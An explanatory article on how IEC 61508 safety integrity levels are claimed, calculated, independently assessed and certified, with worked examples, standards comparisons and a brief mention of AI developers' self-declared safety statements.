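# Independent verification of self-declared safety levels, from IEC 61508 to AI developers

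## What a safety integrity level claims

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system acting correctly when needed. Examples of such systems include the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant, the flame cut-off on a gas burner, the overload indicator on a crane and the signals on a railway. A wall around a storage tank is not part of functional safety, because it protects people without having to act. The main international standard in the field is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its best-known idea is the safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 (most demanding) for how reliably a protective action must work.

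Makers of safety equipment usually declare the safety integrity level (SIL) of their own products, and IEC 61508 specifies who must examine that claim. Developers of large AI models have begun to publish comparable statements about their own models, such as that a model has not reached some dangerous level of ability. The value of such a declaration depends on what it claims, and a SIL covers much more than its single digit suggests.

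IEC 61508 grew out of a dispute over the use of software in safety systems. Until the 1980s, engineers built the logic of these systems from electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers opposed using them for safety. Lundteigen (2026) explains their reasons in *Functional Safety*, a course text at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. Software was harder to inspect than relay wiring and easy to alter, and a fault in it could stay hidden for a long time until a particular operating condition triggered it. The IEC had a draft standard by 1993, which the International Labour Organization (ILO) Encyclopaedia describes under its old number, IEC 1508. The first edition followed in parts between 1998 and 2000, and the IEC published the second on 30 April 2010 (IEC, 2010).

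A third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. Voting on Part 1 is due to close on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and the 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The changes to Part 1 include a clearer distinction between the SIL a function needs and the capability a component has achieved, new requirements on the independence of people who do assurance work, and a clarification of how artificial intelligence fits the scope.

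### The safety function and its target

A SIL applies to a safety function, which is one protective action that a sensor, logic and actuator perform together. IEC's overview slides use the example of a pressure vessel with a valve that must open within 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar, to keep the vessel from bursting. Engineers get that requirement from a hazard analysis. They then use a risk assessment to determine how dependably the valve must open. Here the requirement is SIL 2 with a risk reduction of 150, so the vessel should burst 150 times less often than it would without the safety function.

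The right measure of dependability depends on how often the function has to act. A pressure trip, for example, may sit idle for years. Lundteigen's text classes a function as low-demand if it faces less than one demand a year on average, and as high-demand if it faces one or more. A continuous-mode function runs all the time as part of normal operation. Low-demand functions are measured by PFDavg, the average probability of dangerous failure on demand, which for a pressure trip is the chance that it doesn't work when the pressure rises. High-demand and continuous functions are measured by PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour.

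| SIL | PFDavg (low demand) | Risk reduction factor | PFH (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The risk reduction factor is simply 1 divided by PFDavg. In another example from the IEC slides, a plant without protection would kill one person about every 10 years, and a function with a factor of 80 stretches that to about every 800 years. (One caption on the slide puts the factor of 80 in the SIL 2 band. By the table beside it, it is SIL 1.)

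Each level is ten times stricter than the one below it. At the top of the scale, a PFH of 10⁻⁸ means one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or roughly 11,000 years, which is far longer than anyone could observe. Lundteigen reports that some industries exclude SIL 4 because they find it unrealistic to build and run a function at that level, while many railway signalling functions are rated SIL 4.

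### Failures by chance and failures by mistake

Engineers call it random failure when hardware wears out or breaks by chance. If a thousand identical valves have been in service for years, engineers can count the ones that stuck and compute a failure rate. Systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design, software, installation or use, and counting does not work nearly as well for it. For example, an undersized valve will fail every time the pressure rises fast enough, but an identical valve will never fail this way in a plant where the pressure always rises more slowly.

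Software does not wear out, so all of its faults are systematic. Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, concludes that the traditional way to calculate a system's reliability, adding up the random failure rates of its parts, leaves out every fault introduced by a designer or programmer. Testing is not a practical alternative, because it would take too long to build high confidence.

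The slides from IEC cite a study by the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause was in the specification in 44% of them, in design and implementation in 15%, and in installation and commissioning in 6%. So in well over half the cases, the fault was present before the system went into service. Changes after commissioning accounted for another 20%, and operation and maintenance for the remaining 15%. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to be reliable, but they would have to be badly wrong for worn-out parts, rather than mistakes, to be the main cause.

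The same slides trace the SIL to this problem. In the 1970s designers worried mostly about random hardware failure, but as systems grew more complex they had to give much more attention to systematic failure, and this led to the SIL concept. This history also explains why a grade from 1 to 4 is needed when PFDavg already gives a number. A programmer can't work out how to write or review code from a probability of 10⁻³, but a SIL comes with requirements on how people must do the work.

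### Three conditions at once

A function meets a SIL only if it satisfies three conditions together.

One requirement is a failure calculation. Engineers compute PFDavg or PFH for the whole safety function, from sensor to valve, and the result has to meet the target for the required SIL.

Another is a set of architectural constraints, which limit how simple the hardware may be no matter how good the calculated number looks. They use two quantities. Hardware fault tolerance is the number of dangerous faults that a subsystem can have and still work. With three pressure sensors of which any two must agree to trigger a shutdown, the subsystem survives one dead sensor; if any one of the three is enough, it survives two. The safe failure fraction is the share of failures that either put the equipment into its safe state or show up promptly in its self-diagnosis:

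safe failure fraction = (λS + λDD) / (λS + λDD + λDU)

Here λS is the rate of safe failures, λDD the rate of dangerous failures that the diagnostics detect, and λDU the rate of dangerous failures that they miss. IEC 61508 also separates simple devices with well-known behaviour (type A, such as most valves and switches) from complex ones (type B, such as nearly anything with a processor in it). Lundteigen reproduces the limits, here for a subsystem with no tolerance and with tolerance of one fault:

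| Safe failure fraction | Type A, no tolerance | Type A, one fault | Type B, no tolerance | Type B, one fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | Not allowed | SIL 1 |
| 60–90% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 90–99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| Over 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |

Suppose a function needs SIL 2. The designer can use a single type A pressure transmitter with a safe failure fraction of 75%, but would need two type B transmitters even if their safe failure fraction were higher, at 85%.

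These limits apply even when the calculation comes out right, because engineers do not fully trust the calculation. Lundteigen calls the constraints "brake pads" because someone who uses optimistic failure rates gets a PFDavg that is too low and then builds a system that is too simple. IEC 61508 lets makers with a long and well-documented operating history avoid relying on the safe failure fraction. There is no agreed figure for how long, but Exida, a certification company, suggests 30 million hours across at least 10 different applications. A maker with 1,000 units in the field would take about 3.4 years to collect that many hours, provided that its customers keep good records and share them.

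The remaining condition concerns systematic failure. Since nobody can calculate a trustworthy rate for mistakes, IEC 61508 sets requirements for how people write the specification, which programming methods and tools they use, how they review and test, and what they document. It grades this as systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4. Tables list techniques for each SIL, some mandatory and some "highly recommended", and a team that skips one has to explain why. In Redmill's account, SIL 1 amounts to sound basic engineering with independent assessment, and each higher level adds rigour.

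This condition is the weakest evidence of the three, because careful work makes a good result more likely but does not measure it. In 2000, Redmill repeated a warning from two other safety specialists, Hamilton and Rees, that a system is not SIL 3 merely because the customer wanted SIL 3 and the team followed the SIL 3 process. The team can properly say that it followed the process and that an assessment of the evidence confirmed this. For a system full of software, inferring an actual rate of dangerous failure from that is a matter of judgement, and Redmill thought the evidence usually falls short of proving that the system meets the target. The third edition's effort to separate required SIL from achieved systematic capability suggests that people still confuse the two.

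### A component has no SIL of its own

The phrases "SIL 3 valve" and "SIL 2 transmitter", which are common in catalogues, are wrong if read literally. *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?*, an explanatory note from the automation equipment maker Omron, gives the correct reading: the component can support safety functions up to that level, but this capability is not sufficient to achieve such a function. Software likewise has no SIL apart from the system it runs in.

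A shutdown function needs its sensor, logic unit and valve all to work, so its probability of failure is approximately the sum of theirs. If each part has a PFDavg of 4 × 10⁻³, each is in the SIL 2 band, but the total is 1.2 × 10⁻², which is SIL 1. A buyer who assembles three SIL 2 parts therefore can't assume that the function they perform is also SIL 2.

A device must also suit the plant where it is installed, and a manufacturer's catalogue cannot show whether it does. There are several ways to measure the level of liquid in a tank, but Lundteigen notes that only one or two may give the true level in a given case. A valve with an excellent failure record will still not close if its spring is too weak for the pressure in the pipe.

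Grades also don't simply add up. Redmill once heard that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3" under IEC 61508, and called it dangerous as a general statement. Microchip's *Rationale*, a chip maker's technical note, explains a narrower rule. Two elements with the same systematic capability can together count as one grade higher, but only if they are sufficiently independent of each other, and a designer may take that step only once. Two copies of the same program would share the same bugs, so a second copy adds no protection against systematic failure.

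### A worked example

This example treats the whole chain of a single-channel shutdown function, with no spare sensor, logic unit or valve, as one device. The maker declares a dangerous undetected failure rate λ of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. After such a failure, the function cannot act and no diagnostic has reported the fault, so it stays out of action until someone tests it or needs it. The owner tests it once a year, so the test interval T is 8,760 hours.

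Just after a successful test, the probability that the function is dead is zero. From there it climbs in nearly a straight line, as λ multiplied by the time elapsed, and reaches λT just before the next test. The average over the year is half of that:

PFDavg ≈ λT / 2 = (5 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760) / 2 ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻³

That is SIL 2 on the failure calculation, with a risk reduction factor of about 460. The formula assumes that the yearly test finds every fault and that repair takes no time, so it tends to overstate the risk reduction.

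If the true rate is ten times higher than declared, PFDavg is 2.2 × 10⁻² and the function is SIL 1. If it is a hundred times higher, PFDavg is about 0.2, which is worse than SIL 1, and the function would fail on roughly one demand in five. The function also drops to SIL 1 if the declared rate is right but the owner tests it only every five years, which makes PFDavg 1.1 × 10⁻².

If the true rate of dangerous failure were a hundred times the declared one, the owner would notice fairly soon, because the function would fail dangerously about every two years. An error of a factor of ten would be harder to notice. The declared rate means one dangerous failure in some 228 years and the true rate would mean one in 23, so an owner with a single such function would have about a two in three chance of seeing ten clean yearly tests in a row. The architectural constraints would not expose the error either,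 because the safe failure fraction is a ratio and does not change if the maker underestimates all the rates by the same factor.

The maker must supply failure data in the safety manual that IEC 61508 requires with a compliant component, but a buyer learns little from a rate in the manual about how the maker got it. *Using Safety Application Notes to Aid Safety Designs* (Borres, 2026), a series by a functional safety engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, derives such a rate for a voltage regulator that feeds a logic controller. Borres starts with a total of 7.15 failures per billion hours, taken from a standard prediction method, and divides it among eight ways the chip can fail. In 29% of failures the output drops to around zero, which is safe. In 24% the output sticks close to the input voltage, which destroys the controller and the safety function with it. Borres then assumes that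 an overvoltage shut-off catches 60% of the dangerous overvoltage failures, the most that the standard lets a designer claim for that technique.

From these figures, the safe failure fraction of the chip is about 68%. If the shut-off caught 40% rather than the assumed 60%, the fraction would be about 58%, and the limit for a single type A device in the table above would fall from SIL 2 to SIL 1, although the chip itself would be the same. Borres states the assumptions openly, but a buyer who sees only the final rate cannot question the 60%. Redmill complains that people say a system "is SIL 2" when they have only calculated or estimated a failure rate, and that anyone who takes an optimistic estimate at face value may install the wrong equipment.

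So someone other than the buyer has to examine the inputs, and it matters who does. In first-party checking, the maker examines its own product. In second-party checking, the customer or someone acting for the customer does, and in third-party checking, a body independent of both does. The IEC does none of this checking. In the foreword to the draft third edition of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the IEC states that it does not itself attest conformity and takes no responsibility for the certification bodies that do.

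## How an independent assessor checks the claim

Under IEC 61508, a functional safety assessor tests the SIL claim and must have some independence from the people who did the work. Project teams also run several checks of their own, with names so similar that people in the industry mix them up.

### Four kinds of check

In the pressure vessel example from the IEC slides, the valve has to open within 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar. This safety function has to meet SIL 2 and reduce risk by a factor of 150. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), a guide from a British industry group, collects the definitions from the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which is still in force.

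Verification confirms that one phase of the work produced what it was supposed to. For the vessel, an engineer might compare the program in the logic unit with its design document and confirm that both have a trip point of 2.6 bar. Teams verify at every phase, often one document or component at a time.

Validation confirms that the finished system meets its safety requirements specification, the document that lists what each safety function must do. Once the valve is installed, the team applies 2.6 bar to the sensor and times the valve's response. This differs from commissioning, which gets the equipment running.

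A functional safety audit examines whether the planned procedures are suitable and whether people follow them. An auditor might check that each of the last ten changes to the vessel's program has the signed review the company's procedure requires, but does not judge whether the vessel is safe.

A functional safety assessment is an "investigation, based on evidence, to judge the functional safety achieved". The assessor reads the results of the verification, validation and audit, then judges whether the valve, sensor and logic unit will cut the risk by a factor of 150. This includes checking whether 2.6 bar and 2 seconds were the right figures to begin with.

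Suppose the hazard analysis overlooked a chemical reaction that can burst the vessel in one second. The program matches its design document, the valve opens in 1.8 seconds as specified, and every change has its signature, so the vessel passes verification, validation and audit. Only the assessor has the task of questioning the specification itself. (An assessor can of course overlook the reaction too.)

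IEC 61508 requires both audit and assessment. The 61508 Association finds that many people confuse the two, partly because assessors rely on audit records and use audit techniques. Some guidance merges them. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003), which adapts IEC 61508 for American mines, includes the audit's check on whether people follow procedures in its definition of an assessment.

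### What clause 8 requires

The rules for assessment are in clause 8 of Part 1. Most of them appear in the final draft that the IEC circulated in 1997, and the 2010 edition tightened several.

The clause first requires that one or more people be appointed to judge the functional safety achieved. They must be competent for the particular job. An annex lists what to consider when judging their competence, including knowledge of the technology and the law. According to the annex, this check should be stricter when the SIL is higher or the design is newer.

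The assessors must have access to everyone involved in any phase of the work, and to all relevant information, hardware and software. For the vessel, they can read the program, inspect the valve and question the person who chose 2.6 bar. Without this access, they could judge only the documents the team chose to hand over.

The assessment covers every phase of the safety lifecycle, from the first concept and hazard analysis through design, installation and operation to decommissioning. It also covers tools such as the compiler, which turns source code into the program the logic unit runs, because a faulty compiler can introduce a fault even when the source code is correct.

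The 2010 edition widened this task in two ways. Under the 1997 draft, assessors had to judge how far the project had met the standard's objectives and requirements. The 2010 edition requires them to judge whether the functional safety achieved is adequate, based on those objectives and requirements. They must also include suppliers' claims in the assessment, such as the failure rates in a safety manual. *Functional safety assessment*, a 2012 guide from the automation company ABB, quotes the newer clauses.

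Before the assessment starts, the assessors and the managers responsible for functional safety must both approve a plan. The plan lists the assessors, their competence and their level of independence, and sets the scope, resources and expected outputs. The people being assessed therefore have a say in the scope but cannot set it alone.

An assessment can follow each phase or several phases together, but one must take place before the hazard is present, which for the vessel means before anyone puts it under pressure. In each later assessment, the assessor checks the work done since the previous one and whether the team acted on the earlier recommendations. If a modification affects functional safety, the team must return to the appropriate phase and repeat all the later ones.

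At the end, the assessors recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection, but clause 8 of the 1997 draft gives them no power to stop a project.

*The art of assessing functional safety through the supply chain*, an article by Nunns, a specialist at ABB, explains what these verdicts mean in practice. Acceptance means that enough evidence shows the project met the relevant requirements. Qualified acceptance means that evidence is missing and the team must take remedial action, within an agreed period if the project is still at an early stage. The missing evidence may have no material effect on safety. Rejection means that the gaps leave the assessors seriously concerned about whether the system is safe, and the system is reassessed after the repairs.

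In Nunns's experience, many qualified acceptances arise because a client never formally reviewed and approved key documents. Others result from poor safety requirements specifications or weak failure data for third-party parts. Testing the equipment would not have revealed these problems, because none of them is a fault in the equipment itself.

The 2010 edition also set minimum contents for the assessor's report. The report must identify exactly what the assessors examined, the conditions they assumed, the evidence they used, and each departure from the standard with its classification. A reader can therefore see, for example, that a favourable verdict on the vessel assumed a yearly test of the valve.

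There is no fixed method for the assessment. The 61508 Association suggests an ordinary audit routine. The assessor prepares checklists and meets the team, and a contact person gathers the evidence. The assessor then goes through it clause by clause, discusses the open points and writes the report. The Association wants this to be collaborative, and suggests that an assessor who meets a defensive team may need to be less critical and more helpful. This advice carries some risk, because an assessor who helps solve a problem must later judge the solution. Nunns's code of conduct for assessors addresses this by allowing advice only where it cannot compromise independence.

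### Five stages in the process industries

IEC 61511, the version of the standard for chemical plants, refineries and similar sites, ties assessment to particular points in a project. The 61508 Association lists five stages:

| Stage | When it takes place |
|---|---|
| 1 | After the hazard and risk assessment, once the safety requirements specification exists |
| 2 | After the design of the safety system |
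| 3 | After installation and final validation, with operating and maintenance procedures written |
| 4 | After some experience of operation and maintenance |
| 5 | After a modification, and before decommissioning |

Stage 3 is the only mandatory stage because it is the last chance to check the system before the hazard appears. The assessor has to confirm that the hazard assessment is complete, the system matches its specification, the staff are trained, and the team has resolved the recommendations from earlier assessments.

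Many operators plan only this stage. The 61508 Association considers that a misreading of the rule and a false economy, because the amount of assessment work stays the same but the findings arrive too late to be useful. If an assessor finds at stage 1 that the vessel's valve must open in one second instead of two, the project team corrects a line in a document. At stage 3, the same finding may require a new valve and delay start-up, which gives the team a strong reason to dispute it.

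At stage 4, plant records can replace the designers' assumptions. If the designers expected the pressure in the vessel to reach 2.6 bar once in ten years, but it does so five times a year, the function isn't in the low-demand class they used for their calculation. Sammarco and Fries likewise recommend periodic follow-up assessments in mines to check whether a machine still has the integrity found in the first assessment.

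### How independent the assessor must be

IEC 61508 has three grades of independence, and Sammarco and Fries reproduce two of the definitions. An independent person is separate from the activities of the phase under assessment and has no direct responsibility for them. An independent department is separate from the departments responsible for those activities. An independent organisation, according to a note in the 1997 draft, is separate from the developers in its management and other resources.

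Two tables in clause 8 set the minimum grade. One covers the design and construction of the safety system, including its software, and bases the grade on the SIL. The other covers the rest of the lifecycle, such as hazard analysis, installation and operation, and bases the grade on how bad the consequences of a failure would be. Consequence A is a minor injury, B is a serious permanent injury or one death, C is several deaths, and D is very many deaths. Using the SIL to set the grade for the hazard analysis would be awkward, because the team derives the SIL from that analysis.

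The entries in the two tables of the 1997 draft are the same, so one grid can hold both:

| Assessor | Consequence A or SIL 1 | Consequence B or SIL 2 | Consequence C or SIL 3 | Consequence D or SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | Sufficient | Sufficient for familiar designs | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| Independent department | Optional | Minimum for unfamiliar designs | Sufficient for familiar designs | Insufficient |
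| Independent organisation | Optional | Optional | Minimum for unfamiliar designs | Minimum |

If one system performs several safety functions, the function with the highest SIL determines the grade for all of them.

Yokogawa, which makes control systems, reproduces the 2010 edition's SIL table on its page *Functional Safety Assessments*. The table has the same pattern, but the wording is firmer. The 1997 draft "highly recommended" a grade and let a company go below it if it wrote down its reasons. In the 2010 table, the grade is the minimum required and anything less is insufficient.

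At consequences B and C, and at SIL 2 and SIL 3, the tables offer two adjacent grades. Clause 8 lists five factors that push towards the more independent one:

- little previous experience with a similar design
- greater complexity
- a more novel design
- more novel technology
- a lack of standardised design features

Earlier projects have already exposed the usual mistakes in a familiar design, so a colleague of the designers knows where to look for them. A new design has no such history, and a colleague is also likely to share the designers' assumptions and overlook the same things. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026), written by a consultant at a company that sells assessments, justifies the whole scheme in a similar way. It says that independence protects against people's tendency to confirm their own work, as well as against technical error.

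Yokogawa describes the more independent grade as preferable at SIL 2 and SIL 3. The 1997 draft is stricter. Once the factors point to the more independent grade, the less independent one counts as not recommended, and the company has to justify its choice of grade unless a standard for its industry specifies one.

The company makes this choice about its own work, and it usually has an interest in the cheaper option. ABB's *Functional safety assessment* (2009), an earlier version of the 2012 guide, gives an example. ABB's engineering centres around the world configured the logic units of safety systems. ABB decided that the less independent grade was enough for them because they had built similar systems before, used standard certified platforms and standardised design features, and introduced little that was new. An independent person from the same centre could therefore assess systems up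 to SIL 2. For SIL 3, ABB used assessors directed by its central safety centre.

Each of ABB's reasons matches one of the listed factors, and they are plausible for routine work on a certified platform. But someone could easily write the same four sentences about a project to which they did not apply, and the standard relies on the assessor to object when asked to approve the plan.

Under the note in the 1997 draft, a company with a skilled internal body may use it for assessment even where the tables require an independent organisation, provided that the body is separate from the developers in management and resources. Under the same note, a small company may have to hire an outside organisation to find an independent person, as Omron also explains. The grades therefore measure how separate the assessor is from the development work. The assessor need not come from another company, and an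 outsider who helped with the design does not qualify as independent.

Intertek's consultant reports that training participants were often unsure what independence means in practice, and that many companies discover the problem late. By then the assessors may already be working inside the project team, and an arrangement that was acceptable at SIL 2 may not be at SIL 3.

Other standards set the bar differently:

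- IEC 61511 does not tie independence to the SIL or to the consequences at all. ABB had moved its engineering centres to this standard by the time of its 2012 guide, and the separate rule for SIL 3 systems disappeared. An independent person from the same centre could now assess them, subject to approval of the report by the central safety centre.
- ISO 26262, for cars, grades hazards by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. It requires no functional safety assessment at ASIL A and only recommends one at ASIL B, by someone other than the author of the work. At ASIL C the assessor must come from a different team with a different direct superior. At ASIL D the assessor must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product, but can still work for the same company.
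- EN 50129, for railway signalling, also separates roles within the project. The people who verify and validate a system may not be its designers, with stricter separation at SIL 3 and SIL 4, and the safety assessor has to be independent of the project team.
- The machinery standards IEC 62061 and ISO 13849 did not explicitly require a functional safety assessment when the 61508 Association wrote its guide in 2019.

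The same logic unit could need an outside assessor in one industry and a colleague's review in another, even if its failure would kill the same number of people in both.

### Why assessors do not rely on tests alone

An assessor could in principle ignore how a developer built a system and test it until the results are convincing. A short calculation gives the amount of testing needed.

Let p be the probability that a function fails on a demand, and suppose that the demands are independent of each other. The probability that it works n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the true probability of failure is below p, a tester needs a run so long that a function as bad as p would complete it with a probability of only 1 − C:

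(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C, and therefore n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For the vessel, a risk reduction of 150 means that p is 1/150. At 95% confidence, n is ln(0.05) / ln(149/150), or 448 tests without a failure. If each test takes ten minutes, the team needs about three days, which is feasible.

When p is small, the formula comes to roughly 3/p at 95% confidence. The same rule works for functions that run continuously, with the rate of dangerous failure per hour in place of p and the answer in hours. These are the amounts needed just to show that a function is inside the band for each SIL:

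| SIL | Failure-free demands | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 299 | 3 million |
| 3 | 2,995 | 30 million |
| 4 | 29,956 | 300 million |

A single unit would have to run for more than 3,400 years to reach 30 million hours. A manufacturer with many units in service could reach that total much sooner, but only after selling the product, and the assessment has to be done before the hazard arises.

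If one failure occurs during testing, the tester needs about 4,700 demands instead of 3,000 to support the 10⁻³ limit for SIL 3. If the team then repairs the software, the count should, strictly speaking, restart from zero, because the repaired program is a different program and may contain a new fault.

The formula also depends on conditions that the tests cannot establish. The test demands must resemble the real ones. A new valve that opens 448 times in three days gives little information about a valve that has stood still for eleven months and begun to stick. Somebody must also recognise every failure. The specification must be right too, because the tests only compare the system with it. If the specification allows 1.8 seconds but the vessel needs the valve to open in one, 448 successful tests will make the team more confident in a valve that is too slow.

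Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot show that software meets very demanding targets. In one of them, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini considered what an observer can infer from a long run without failure. If the observer starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, then after t hours without failure the probability of surviving another s hours is t / (t + s). When s equals t, this is one half. Ten years without failure therefore support only even odds of another ten, and a much stronger claim needs evidence beyond the test record.

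Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined targets of the kind used for aircraft controls, around 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. By the rule above, showing that software meets such a target takes about 3 billion hours of testing. They also considered running several separately written programs side by side, so that each needs only modest reliability. The calculation then assumes that the programs fail independently, and confirming this by experiment would take as much testing as before.

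Both arguments apply to numbers far beyond SIL 1 and SIL 2, the levels at which testing can provide much of the evidence. At higher levels an assessor needs other evidence, and most of it concerns how people did the work. The 61508 Association reasons that functional safety depends mainly on preventing and removing systematic failures, which takes good management and planning. So the assessor looks at who wrote the specification and whether they were competent, how reviewers found mistakes and what happened next, and whether each hazard leads to a requirement and each requirement to a test. Specifications often omit the real demand rate, the required speed of response, what counts as a successful action, and what the system should do when it detects a fault in itself.

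Assessors may give such evidence different weight. ABB concedes in both versions of its guide that assessments often rest on subjective judgement, especially in the early phases. Two competent assessors could read the same file on the vessel and disagree about whether it supports SIL 2.

This makes the assessment depend heavily on the assessor's own knowledge. Nunns warns against using checklists rigidly or as the only guide to whether the evidence is sufficient. The 61508 Association observes that the most serious problems tend to be in areas a project has not addressed at all, and that people working outside their experience often do not know what they are missing. An assessor with the same gap in knowledge would find all the vessel's documents in order and miss the reaction that bursts it in one second.

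## Self-declarations, certificates and where they have gone wrong

A functional safety assessment ends in a report, but a buyer often gets only a certificate of a page or two. IEC 61508 does not require this certificate or set rules for its contents. For a component whose maker claims compliance, the standard requires an independent assessment and a safety manual with the failure data and the conditions of safe use. According to the 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), a component therefore complies without a certificate if it has a proper assessment and a sound safety manual, but a certificate does not make up for a missing manual.

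Anyone can issue a "certificate", in any form, even if it covers only a few clauses of the standard or has no assessment behind it. Buyers still ask for certificates. Makers find them useful too, because a certificate saves them from proving compliance again for every project or sale, as the 61508 Association's *CASS Accredited Certification* explains.

### From self-declaration to accredited certificate

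The simplest document is a self-declaration, in which the maker states that its own product is, say, "suitable for SIL 2". A full assessment may support the claim. At the lower SILs, clause 8 accepts an independent colleague as the assessor, so a maker can satisfy the standard without hiring anyone. But a maker can also issue a self-declaration with no supporting evidence, and the wording may be the same.

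A certificate from an outside body means that a second party has looked at the product, but its value depends on the body, because certifiers share no common method. Intertek, which sells assessments, warns in *What IEC 61508 Certificates Really Mean* (2026) that certifiers interpret the standard differently and that their certificates and reports vary considerably in depth.

Accreditation adds a check on the certifier. The international standard ISO/IEC 17065 sets requirements for the competence and impartiality of bodies that certify products. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, audits the certifier for a particular kind of work.

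| Document | Who signs it | Who checks the signer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The maker | Nobody outside the company |
| Non-accredited certificate | A certifier | The buyer, if anyone |
| Accredited certificate | A certifier | A national accreditation body |

Accreditors visit certifiers only occasionally and look at a sample of their work. The 61508 Association considers many non-accredited certificates good and some accredited ones poor, and claims only that accreditation brings more checks. Accreditation also limits the advice a certifier can give a maker, so a maker new to the field may need to pay a consultant as well.

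A product with any kind of certificate may still lack the formal functional safety assessment that clause 8 requires. The same work can count as both certification and assessment, but only if the certifier and the maker agree that it does. The Association finds it "not unusual" for the certifier to believe it has sold a simple certification while the maker believes it has bought the formal assessment.

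The British government funded a scheme to give everyone the same assessment method, Conformity Assessment of Safety-related Systems (CASS), soon after the first edition of IEC 61508 came out in 1998. The 61508 Association's *CASS* describes the core of the scheme as a set of free templates. Each lists the points an assessor has to evaluate, with space for the clause of the standard, the maker's evidence and the assessor's opinion of that evidence. A maker can fill them in to support a self-declaration, and an accredited certifier can adopt them as its procedure. A maker whose certifier works some other way can still use them to question the certifier's approach.

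The government money has since ended, and volunteers in a not-for-profit association now maintain the scheme. *The CASS Guide* (CASS Scheme Association, 2023) includes conditions for accredited certifiers and for use of the CASS logo. The templates make an assessment easier to follow, but the certifier and the accreditation body still decide how rigorous it is. No certification scheme for IEC 61508 is accepted worldwide.

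Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ask for more than accreditation in their draft guide on ordinary commercial electronics in nuclear plants, *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Digital Instrumentation and Control Items* (2022). They accept a SIL certificate as part of the evidence that a device is dependable, but only from an accredited certifier. The company relying on the certificate must also watch either the accreditor audit the certifier or the certifier assess a product, and the observation must be repeated every three years. Several companies can share one observation, but each remains responsible for ensuring that it was adequate. NRC staff observed ANAB's accreditation of the certifier Exida in 2021.

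### What a buyer should ask for

The assessment report matters more than the certificate. William Goble of Exida gave his rule as "No report; no validity" in a blog post that predates ISO/IEC 17065, and Intertek gives the same advice. Buyers can't always get the report, because certifiers and makers generally treat it as confidential. In *SIL certs can seriously impair plant safety* (Process Engineering, 2008), an engineer complained in the trade press that makers of valves, transmitters and controllers all refused to release their reports. The safety manual should still contain the failure data, but without the report the buyer can't see how they were derived. A lot can depend on one assumed percentage, as it did with Borres's voltage regulator.

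A certificate may cover fewer parts of IEC 61508 than the product needs. Part 1 covers management, Part 2 hardware and Part 3 software. The 61508 Association gives the example of a level sensor that relies on software for its safety function. If the maker asks the certifier to leave out Part 3, or the sensor fails that part, the Association thinks the certifier should issue a report and no certificate. Certifiers don't have to follow this advice.

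The certificate also has to match the version and configuration on sale. Software changes often, and a certificate for version 2 gives no assurance about version 3. A safety controller may come with dozens of modules that customers can combine, and the certificate tends to give the SIL for the best configuration. Other configurations of the same controller may not achieve any SIL. The safety manual should give these details, along with the temperature range, test interval and other conditions that the declared level depends on.

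A certificate's age also matters, because some certificates rest on a single examination of the product type, while others include inspection of production samples or regular return visits. BSI, the British certifier, visits holders of its functional safety mark once a year to review changes to the product and how they make it. If a certificate is several years old and nobody has been back, the buyer knows only how the maker worked at the time of the assessment. The NRC also recommends confirming with the certifier that the certificate is genuine and still valid.

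### Predicted failure rates and field experience

Many declared failure rates are predictions, usually made with a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA), a method that Exida's *Combining field failure data* credits to the company's own engineers. The analyst lists the parts of a device, takes a failure rate for each part from a database, works out what each failure would do to the output, and adds up the results. Borres's analysis of the voltage regulator used a similar method. Exida says it predicts failure rates because a product often becomes obsolete before anyone has collected enough field data on it.

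IEC 61508 lets a maker base a SIL claim on such a prediction without ever confirming it in the field. Angela Summers of the safety engineering firm SIS-TECH, who had reviewed a range of safety manuals, objected to this in *IEC 61508 Product Approvals*, shortly before the standard's 2010 edition appeared. She cites an industry guideline on pressure transmitters, the sensors that many shutdown functions depend on. The makers' theoretical mean times to a dangerous failure were three to ten times longer than those from plants that had used the transmitters. In the single-channel example from the first section, a tenfold error turned a SIL 2 function into a SIL 1 function.

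Summers attributes much of the gap to what the analysts leave out. They exclude wear because they consider it outside the product's useful life, and they treat plugging, corrosion and electrical interference as the customer's responsibility. They also have to decide which failures are dangerous without knowing the plant where the product will be used. If a solenoid valve loses power because its coil burns out, for example, the failure is safe where loss of power triggers the shutdown but dangerous where the shutdown needs power.

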